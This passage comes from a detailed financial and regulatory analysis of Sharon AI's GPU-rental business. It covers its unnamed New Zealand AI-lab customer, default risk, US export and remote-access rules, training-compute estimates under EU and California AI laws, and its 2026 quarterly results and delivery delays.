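These proposals seem unlikely to stop Sharon AI's first deployment. The Greens' pause would apply to consents for new data centres, and Luxon said the amount of generation required would depend on size, with the firm requirement aimed at large sites. The proposals matter more for the company's later expansion, because a pause would delay new data halls by at least a year and a generation requirement could raise their rent.

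The election left the matter open. Final results on 27 November showed the governing coalition short of a majority, so Luxon needed the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

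## The unnamed AI lab: credit, export rules and training scale

Sharon AI had not named the lab by early December 2026, and no established news outlet appears to have identified it. In the July release, Manning called it "another AI native", meaning a company whose main business is AI. Sharon AI lists AI natives separately from enterprise, government, hyperscale and research customers, so the buyer is probably not a hyperscale company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

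The lab's home country is also unknown. On SharonAI's August earnings call, Manning said demand from the US and Asia was equally strong. The price rules out more candidates than the description does, because few AI startups could pay US$264 million a year without large investors or a parent company.

Other neoclouds also keep customers' names private. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Firmus announced a contract for about 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne without naming the buyer. A lab may not want its competitors to know how much computing it is adding, and a neocloud may not want rivals approaching its customers.

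### When a listed company can withhold a name

US securities rules require a company to identify the other party when it signs a material contract outside the ordinary course of business. Renting out GPUs is Sharon AI's ordinary business, so it can usually choose whether to announce a customer contract and how much to say. The main exception is a contract on which the business substantially depends. The New Zealand contract made up about 16% of Sharon AI's total contract value in July, so the company could argue that the exception did not apply.

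A company that has to file a contract publicly can still black out details it treats as confidential, as long as they are not material to investors. But it cannot leave out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. For example, it would be risky to describe a newly formed company with no products as a "global AI Lab".

Sharon AI's accounts may show how much the lab pays. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose the revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of its total, but it does not have to name the customer. The lab will probably reach that threshold in 2027 if billing starts on schedule. The annual report due in early 2028 should then show the lab's payments under a label such as "Customer A".

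### What protects Sharon AI if the lab cannot pay

The take-or-pay terms don't protect Sharon AI if the lab has no money. The New Zealand lab accounts for about 28% of the contract value that Nvidia does not guarantee, according to Sean's figures for November.

Many AI labs spend more than they earn and pay their suppliers with investors' money. Such a lab could fail quickly if investors stopped funding it. A lab that could still pay might demand a lower price. If the market price fell to US$2.50 per GPU-hour, a lab paying US$4.30 for about 7,000 GPUs would be paying US$110 million a year more than the market price. Sharon AI might accept a cut rather than risk a dispute and an empty data hall.

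A prepayment reduces Sharon AI's loss from a default if the contract lets it keep the unused part. This protection shrinks over time if the company deducts some of the prepayment from every bill, and lasts longer if the prepayment covers the final months. Sharon AI's customer deposits of about US$0.8 billion equal 17% of the contract value that Nvidia does not guarantee, but the lab's share of those deposits is not public.

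Escrow mainly helps before the cluster is working. The lab can recover its money if Sharon AI fails to deliver, and Sharon AI knows the money exists. That protection ends once the lab accepts the cluster and the cash leaves escrow.

A guarantee can last for the whole contract. If the lab signed through a small subsidiary, its parent company could promise to pay the subsidiary's bills. That promise would be worth little if the whole group failed. A bank's promise is safer, and Sharon AI required US$140 million of bank security from ESDS. Sharon AI has not said whether the lab in the New Zealand deal provided anything similar.

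Sharon AI would also keep control of the GPUs and could rent them to someone else, but it would first have to erase the lab's data and retest the machines. If the lab went bankrupt in the US, it could abandon the contract, leaving Sharon AI to claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors, who often recover only a small part of what they are owed. The rules could differ in the lab's home country.

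### An example: the lab fails after two years

Suppose the lab pays US$22 million a month for two years and then fails. Sharon AI needs six months to find new customers for the 7,000 GPUs, and those customers pay US$2.50 per GPU-hour, 42% less than the lab did. The lab had prepaid 10% of the contract, to be deducted evenly from its bills over five years, and had provided a bank guarantee worth six months of charges.

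| Last three years of the contract | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Charges the lab had agreed to pay | 792 |
| Income from new customers over 30 months | −383 |
| Unused prepayment kept by Sharon AI | −79 |
| Bank guarantee | −132 |
| Remaining loss | 198 |

With the costs from the earlier profit model, Sharon AI would still make about US$200 million before tax over the five years, half of what it would have made if the lab had paid in full. This assumes the equipment is worth nothing at the end. Without the bank guarantee, the profit would be about US$67 million. Without the guarantee or the prepayment, Sharon AI would roughly break even.

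Sharon AI's immediate problem would be covering about US$53 million in equipment loan payments and up to US$26 million in running costs during the six months without a customer. It would have spent the prepayment on hardware years earlier, so the total of up to about US$79 million would have to come from the bank guarantee or the company's other funds.

With the new customers, the cluster would bring in US$101 million a year after running costs, US$4 million less than the loan payments of US$105 million. Sharon AI would need about US$2.57 per GPU-hour to cover the loan from the cluster's income alone.

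The result depends heavily on the rental market. Each extra month without a customer would cost about US$13 million in lost rent, and each 10-cent fall in the hourly price would cost US$15 million over the 30 months. The lab could also fail because the market is weak, so an hourly price of US$2.50 may be too optimistic.

A wider loss of confidence in AI might make it hard for the lab to raise the money for its bills, and at the same time would make it harder for Sharon AI to refinance its own debt. A bank guarantee would still pay out, but a promise from a struggling parent company and the resale value of the GPUs would be less dependable.

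### Can Nvidia's GPUs go to New Zealand?

US export rules cover Nvidia's advanced GPUs, even those made outside the US. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which shipments need a licence based on the destination and who will receive the chips.

New Zealand is a close US partner, and BIS does not generally require a licence to send these GPUs there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception in that rule for 18 allies and partners, including New Zealand.

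BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) reports that BIS had not issued a replacement by 5 June 2026. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, said in May 2026 that BIS had to submit its decision not to enforce the rule to Congress before the decision could formally take effect. The office cannot force BIS to enforce the rule, so its finding probably has little practical effect.

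On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in a restricted group. This applies even if the chips are going to a country such as New Zealand. Sharon AI is an Australian company incorporated in Delaware, so its own ownership should not be an obstacle.

The GPUs remain under US export rules after they arrive. If Sharon AI sold them after a default to a Chinese-owned company, it would need a licence even if the machines never left the building. That reduces the number of possible buyers.

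### Remote use and checks on customers

The lab will use the GPUs over a network without receiving any hardware. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. A foreign lab can therefore often rent chips it could not import.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government apply export controls to remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The office of Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that BIS "has no authority to require a license" under existing law when foreign companies train models this way (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

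The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill had not become law by 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Sharon AI's contract runs into the early 2030s, so the rules could easily change while the lab is using the cluster. Sharon AI has not said who would bear the loss if a new law stopped it from serving the lab.

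Existing law restricts some remote use. BIS said in a May 2025 policy statement that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A US person who supports such training may need a licence too.

A cluster reserved for one Chinese-owned lab would be a harder case, because BIS might argue that the GPUs were really destined for the lab. Sharon AI bought them for that customer and promised it their use for five years. Sharon AI could reply that it owns and operates the machines. The May 2026 guidance on ownership, as Rosenbaum and Levitt describe it, does not settle this. Nothing public suggests that the lab in the New Zealand deal is Chinese-owned, but describing it as "global" does not rule that out.

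US export rules do not give a neocloud one fixed checklist for renting out GPUs in New Zealand. Sharon AI must still avoid prohibited customers and uses, and it cannot escape responsibility by ignoring obvious warning signs. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of both customers and end users. In this case, Sharon AI would reasonably need to:

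- trace the lab's ownership to its ultimate parent
- compare the lab, its owners and its directors with US sanctions and export blacklists
- ask what the lab will use the cluster for, and on whose behalf
- forbid the lab from passing access to another company without approval, and monitor for signs that it has done so.

The last check matters because a lab that needs less computing than it expected may want to sublet some of its GPUs, and the new user could be one Sharon AI would have refused.

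BIS has set stricter conditions for some chips sold directly to China. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 allows it to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says the conditions include customer checks and safeguards on remote access. These conditions do not apply to GPUs sent to New Zealand, but they are a useful guide to US officials' concerns.

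### What 7,000 GPUs could train

The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. If the lab has 7,000 GB300s, a 90-day run would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

1. Nvidia lists 360 petaflops for a rack of 72 GPUs using 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each GPU has a listed speed of 5 petaflops.
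2. The listed speed assumes that the GPU can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Ordinary training rarely allows this, so the useful maximum is 2.5 petaflops.
3. At that speed, 7,000 GPUs could perform 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
4. Delays in moving data and occasional faults keep real training well below the maximum. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
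5. Ninety days have about 7.8 million seconds, which gives a total of 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

With B300s, the result would be only about 10% lower, so the uncertainty over the chip model makes little difference.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Another rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. By these rules, the cluster could train a model with about 670 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens in 90 days. Labs often depart from the second rule by training a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on more text.

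The next table shows how long the cluster would need for larger and smaller totals. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 because their developers did not publish them.

| Training total | Operations | Days on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 17 |
| GPT-4, released in 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 33 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 165 |
| Grok 4, released in 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 827 |

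The New Zealand cluster could therefore train a model at GPT-4's scale in about a month, but would need more than two years to train one at Grok 4's scale. A lab competing at the frontier would probably use it to train smaller models, run experiments, or serve users, and do its largest training runs elsewhere.

Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten these times, because the GB300's listed speed is twice as high in that format. At the same utilisation, a 90-day run would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just above California's threshold.

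### Which AI laws would apply

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Training the model in New Zealand would not exempt a lab that offers it in the EU.

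California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above US$500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

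Renting out the GPUs does not by itself make Sharon AI the developer under either law. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers and assess whether they planned to train a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The EU law could still affect Sharon AI through its contract with the lab. Developers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. A lab covered by that duty would probably require Sharon AI to have security controls in the New Zealand hall and to report any break-in promptly. Sharon AI completed a SOC 2 Type II report in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sean. For this type of report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The report would not cover a New Zealand hall that had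 not yet opened, so the lab may well want a separate inspection before it moves an unreleased model there.

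## August to December 2026: delivery, customer acceptance and results

In the September quarter of 2026, Sharon AI added more than US$1 billion of equipment to its balance sheet and earned US$9.9 million in revenue. Customers had accepted only a small share of the machines. Revenue from the New Zealand contract was not due to start until 2027, so the clusters in Australia are the best evidence so far of whether the company can deliver on time.

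### More capacity and another customer

On 4 August Sharon AI announced the US$373 million contract with an AI platform, starting with 2,048 B300s in Australia at just over US$4 per GPU-hour. BTW Media reported that the company does not expect revenue from the contract until the first quarter of 2027. It also pointed out that commitments were growing faster than public evidence of powered halls, accepted hardware and cash.

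Two days later the company raised its secured capacity from 132 MW to 212 MW. It had started the year with 54 MW. On SharonAI's August earnings call, Manning said the extra 80 MW was in Australia and came from a new partner he did not name. He thought some of it might be ready late in 2026 and was sure of the first quarter of 2027.

The addition left 92 MW to sell. Manning called this a strong position because demand had consistently exceeded supply. Later in the call he said the company had to have customers and financing in place before it signed up for more space, which seems inconsistent with having 92 MW unsold. At the US$150 per kilowatt a month assumed in the profit model above, the unsold space would cost about US$166 million a year if the landlords' fees began before customers arrived. By November Sharon AI had contracted another 9 MW.

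### Why a rising share price caused a US$430.4 million loss

Sharon AI (2026) reported its June-quarter results on 6 August. Revenue was US$1.9 million, about five times the figure a year earlier, and the net loss was US$430.4 million. Most of the loss, US$400.4 million, came from revaluing the company's convertible notes after its share price rose.

Sharon AI carries these notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for on the date of the accounts. Their value rises when the share price does, and because the notes are a debt, Sharon AI records any increase as a loss.

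Suppose a lender pays US$1,000 for a note that converts into 20 shares, when the shares trade at US$50. By the end of the quarter the price is US$85, so the 20 shares are worth US$1,700. The company carries the note at US$1,700 or more and reports a loss of at least US$700. The company has paid nothing extra, and if the holder never converts, it owes only the US$1,000 and the interest. If the shares fall back to US$50 in the next quarter, the company reports a gain that reverses most of the loss.

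Sharon AI's shares rose much further than that. They listed at US$30 in February, according to Capital Brief, and closed at US$52.75 on 8 May, according to Stock Analysis' *SharonAI Holdings Inc. (SHAZ)* (2026). By 30 June the price was US$85.55. Capital Brief attributes US$26 million of the company's US$39.8 million loss for 2025 to the same kind of revaluation, so the effect was already present that year.

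The revaluation used no cash, but it reflected a real loss to shareholders. The number of ordinary shares rose by 23.8 million in the first half of 2026, and the February and June share sales account for only about 10.9 million of that. Noteholders probably received most of the other 13 million by converting their notes. Judging by the changes in the balance sheet, they gave up notes carried at roughly US$600 million, or a little under US$50 a share. Issuing these shares left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

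Excluding all US$423.8 million of non-cash items, the quarterly loss was about US$6.6 million. Sharon AI also reported a profit of US$0.6 million in adjusted EBITDA, a measure that leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and several other items. But the company left in a US$6.5 million gain on its shares in New Era, the buyer of its Texas project. Without that gain, adjusted EBITDA would have been a loss of about US$5.9 million.

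Sharon AI held US$1.86 billion in cash on 30 June. Its operations brought in US$23 million in cash over the half-year because customers had paid US$144 million in deposits. The June balance sheet does not list restricted cash separately, so some of the US$1.86 billion may have been customers' money that Sharon AI could not yet spend.

### The first accepted cluster

Manning told investors on 6 August that Sharon AI had handed over a B300 cluster to a customer that month. He expected to bill the customer for "a full month and a bit" in the September quarter. *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment* then reported the first acceptance under the company's US$950 million contract. The accepted deployment may well be the same cluster.

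Acceptance allowed billing to start and released the cash security from escrow. Sharon AI did not give the cluster's size but described it as the first phase of the contract, with more to follow over the coming months.

The company's revenue puts a rough upper limit on the size of the accepted cluster. Sean gives run-rate revenue of US$50 million a year for September, while the June quarter's revenue was equivalent to less than US$8 million a year. If the accepted cluster accounted for the whole increase of about US$42 million a year, it would have roughly 1,200 to 1,400 GPUs at the prices Sharon AI obtained in 2026. That increase would be 22% of the US$190 million a year due under the contract.

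The real share is probably lower. A cluster that started in mid-August and earned US$3.5 million a month would have added about US$5 million to the quarter. With the US$1.9 million from the older business, that makes about US$7 million of the US$9.9 million reported, so another customer had probably started paying earlier in the quarter.

### Third-quarter results

The September quarter figures below come from Sean, who drew on the company's filings. The capacity and contract figures date from the August and November results announcements, and the deposit figures are for 30 June and November.

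| | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, US$ million | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| Net loss, US$ million | 430.4 | 43.8 |
| Total contract value, US$ billion | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Contracted capacity, MW | 120 | 129 |
| Customer deposits, US$ million | 144 | about 800 |

The net loss fell by almost 90%, but the June quarter included the large revaluation, so the fall is a poor measure of change in the underlying business. The September quarter's loss could also understate the cost of running the company, because any notes still carried at fair value would have produced a gain if the share price was below US$85.55 at the end of September. The shares had already fallen far below that by early August.

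Sharon AI expects to bill for about 30 MW of the 129 MW from January 2027. Much of the equipment for this had probably arrived by the end of September, when the company had US$1.39 billion of construction in progress and US$89 million of technology equipment in use. Three months earlier it had US$303 million of prepayments for equipment, software and leases, and US$26 million of property and equipment. These assets grew by about US$1.15 billion, or 62% of the cash it held in June, though it may not have paid for everything yet.

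Construction in progress does not reduce profit until the equipment is ready for use and depreciation begins. Spread over six years, US$1.39 billion comes to about US$58 million a quarter, which is more than the net loss for the September quarter and more than half of quarterly revenue at the level Sharon AI is aiming for in January. The company's losses could therefore continue for a while after billing starts, particularly if some clusters go into service before others.

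The deposits grew at the same time as the hardware. When a customer accepts a cluster, Sharon AI can move the equipment out of construction in progress and take the deposit out of escrow. The deposit remains a liability, because the company still owes the customer computing, and becomes revenue as it provides the service.

Anuj Goel, formerly of Macquarie Group, was due to have replaced Tim Broadfoot as chief financial officer by then. He took on fast-growing accounts and the material weakness the company had disclosed in its annual report.

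### Forecasts and outcomes

In May, Manning forecast run-rate revenue of at least US$470 million at the end of 2026, or about US$39 million a month. The November target was 4% to 15% lower and about a month later, at US$400 million to US$450 million in January 2027. To reach it, the company still had to increase its revenue eight- or ninefold in the four months from September.

| Forecast | Made in | Position by November |
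|---|---|---|
| ESDS revenue starts in the third quarter of 2026 | May | ESDS was not paying in full by the end of September |
| The US$950 million contract starts in two stages, by the end of the third and fourth quarters | May | The customer had accepted a first cluster |
| Run-rate revenue reaches at least US$470 million at the end of 2026 | May | The target was US$400–450 million in January 2027 |
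| The first material revenue starts in the fourth quarter of 2026 | August | Most of it depended on acceptance in December and January |

ESDS, the Indian cloud company, accounts for most of the difference. Sharon AI expected revenue from the ESDS contract to begin in the third quarter, and MarketBeat reports that Manning said it would start in September. The contract is worth US$250 million a year, so the 15 days from the planned start on 16 September to the end of the quarter would have brought in about US$10.3 million, more than Sharon AI earned from all its customers that quarter. Starting on 1 January instead would postpone about US$73 million of revenue.

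By August the company had become less definite about timing. Its results release said it expected revenue to "ramp materially from the third quarter", but on the call the same day Manning said the first material revenue would come in the fourth. When an analyst from the broker B. Riley asked whether ESDS would start on 16 September, Manning answered that the machines would turn on at the end of the third quarter.

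By November the company reported that power was on at all 12 sites with contracted customers. Sean interprets the filings to mean that customer sign-off was the remaining obstacle, with the big clusters due to pass their tests in December and January. The reason sign-off was still pending is unclear. Engineers might still be replacing faulty cables, or the customer might be slow to test a cluster that already works. The large amount of construction in progress makes a general hardware shortage less likely, but one late batch of network switches can delay thousands of GPUs.

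The delay also leaves Bleecker Street's doubts about ESDS unresolved. A customer that could not afford US$21 million a month would have a good reason to put off acceptance. There is no public evidence that ESDS has done this, and a complicated installation could easily run three months late for other reasons. Several months of full payments from ESDS would be strong evidence against the short seller's doubts.

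### IREN's delay with Microsoft

IREN, a much larger company that rents out GPUs and is leaving bitcoin mining, also moved a target from the end of 2026 into early 2027, but it explained why. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026) reports that IREN handed over the first of four halls to Microsoft in August. Microsoft then asked it to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that the full 200 MW could serve the newest AI models.

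IREN had aimed to reach contracted run-rate revenue of more than US$4 billion by the end of the year, but now expected to do so in January, or possibly at the end of February, depending on its suppliers. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said the work required new cables, labour and a different installation method. He called the additional capital cost completely immaterial and said the change would not lead to penalties.

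The delay costs much more than the cables. IREN's operating contracts were running at about US$1 billion a year, and each month of delay in starting the remaining US$3 billion a year postpones about US$250 million of revenue. For Sharon AI, the gap between September's run-rate and the midpoint of the January target is US$375 million a year, or about US$31 million a month. That is less than IREN's, but Sharon AI has far less other income to cover its bills.

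IREN develops and owns its data centres, while Sharon AI has to arrange changes to power or cooling with a landlord. A request like Microsoft's might therefore take Sharon AI longer to meet if it affected the building as well as the network. Sharon AI has not attributed its own delays to changes requested by customers.

The New Zealand lab could make a similar request, since AI labs' needs change as they develop new models. It has already asked for more than three times the usual storage. The financial effect would depend on whether the contract lets Sharon AI start billing when it delivers the agreed design or only when the lab accepts the revised one.

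### Progress in New Zealand

The New Zealand contract does not seem to be part of the 30 MW due to be billing from January. The November total minus the later contracts equals the capacity that Sharon AI had sold to customers other than Nvidia in June.

| Contracted capacity | MW | Expected start of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ESDS, the US$950 million contract and smaller customers | 30 | All billing from January 2027 |
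| Nvidia agreement | 72 | First half of 2027, with full billing by the third quarter |
| New Zealand lab (estimate) | 14 | First and second quarters of 2027 |
| AI platform, August | 4 | From the first quarter of 2027 |
| Contracts added by November | 9 | Not known |
| Total | 129 | |

The revenue target fits this reading. ESDS and the US$950 million customer would together pay US$440 million a year, already near the top of the January range. If half of the New Zealand cluster started billing on 1 January, it would add US$132 million a year and take the total well above the range. The first stage therefore looks more likely to start billing in February or March, unless Sharon AI left New Zealand out of the target to be cautious.

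**Start date.** On the August call, Manning did not change the schedule that Sharon AI had given in July. His target of more than 64,000 GPUs by mid-2027 covered both countries, and the company could hardly reach it without the roughly 7,000 planned for New Zealand.

The November statement about power at all 12 sites would include New Zealand if taken literally, because the lab is a contracted customer. That would be good news, since a late grid connection can delay a project by months. But the statement does not mention New Zealand specifically, and a site can have power before it has the full 14 MW or a working liquid cooling system.

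Manning did not name a landlord on the August call either. The extra 80 MW is all in Australia, so it adds no capacity in New Zealand.

Manning gave no delivery date for the GPUs on the August call. Sean writes that Sharon AI's chips are in both Australia and New Zealand, but this is a general description of the business and weak evidence that the lab's machines have arrived.

Financing could also affect the schedule. The earlier estimates put the cost of equipment for the New Zealand and Nvidia projects at about US$3.4 billion together. The cash Sharon AI held in June would not cover both, especially after its purchases in the September quarter. Manning said in August that lenders had finished their technical checks and that the company was "very advanced on debt facilities".

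Borrowing may have become harder since then. On its November call, IREN cut its planned capital spending for the year and blamed conditions in the financial markets. Nvidia's guarantee for Sharon AI's Melbourne project does not cover New Zealand, where lenders would have to rely on the unnamed lab's credit.

The timetable leaves little room for a delay in funding. Sharon AI would have to order the first GPUs for New Zealand by about 9 December to start billing before the end of March, assuming the delivery times Manning quoted in May and two weeks for acceptance tests.
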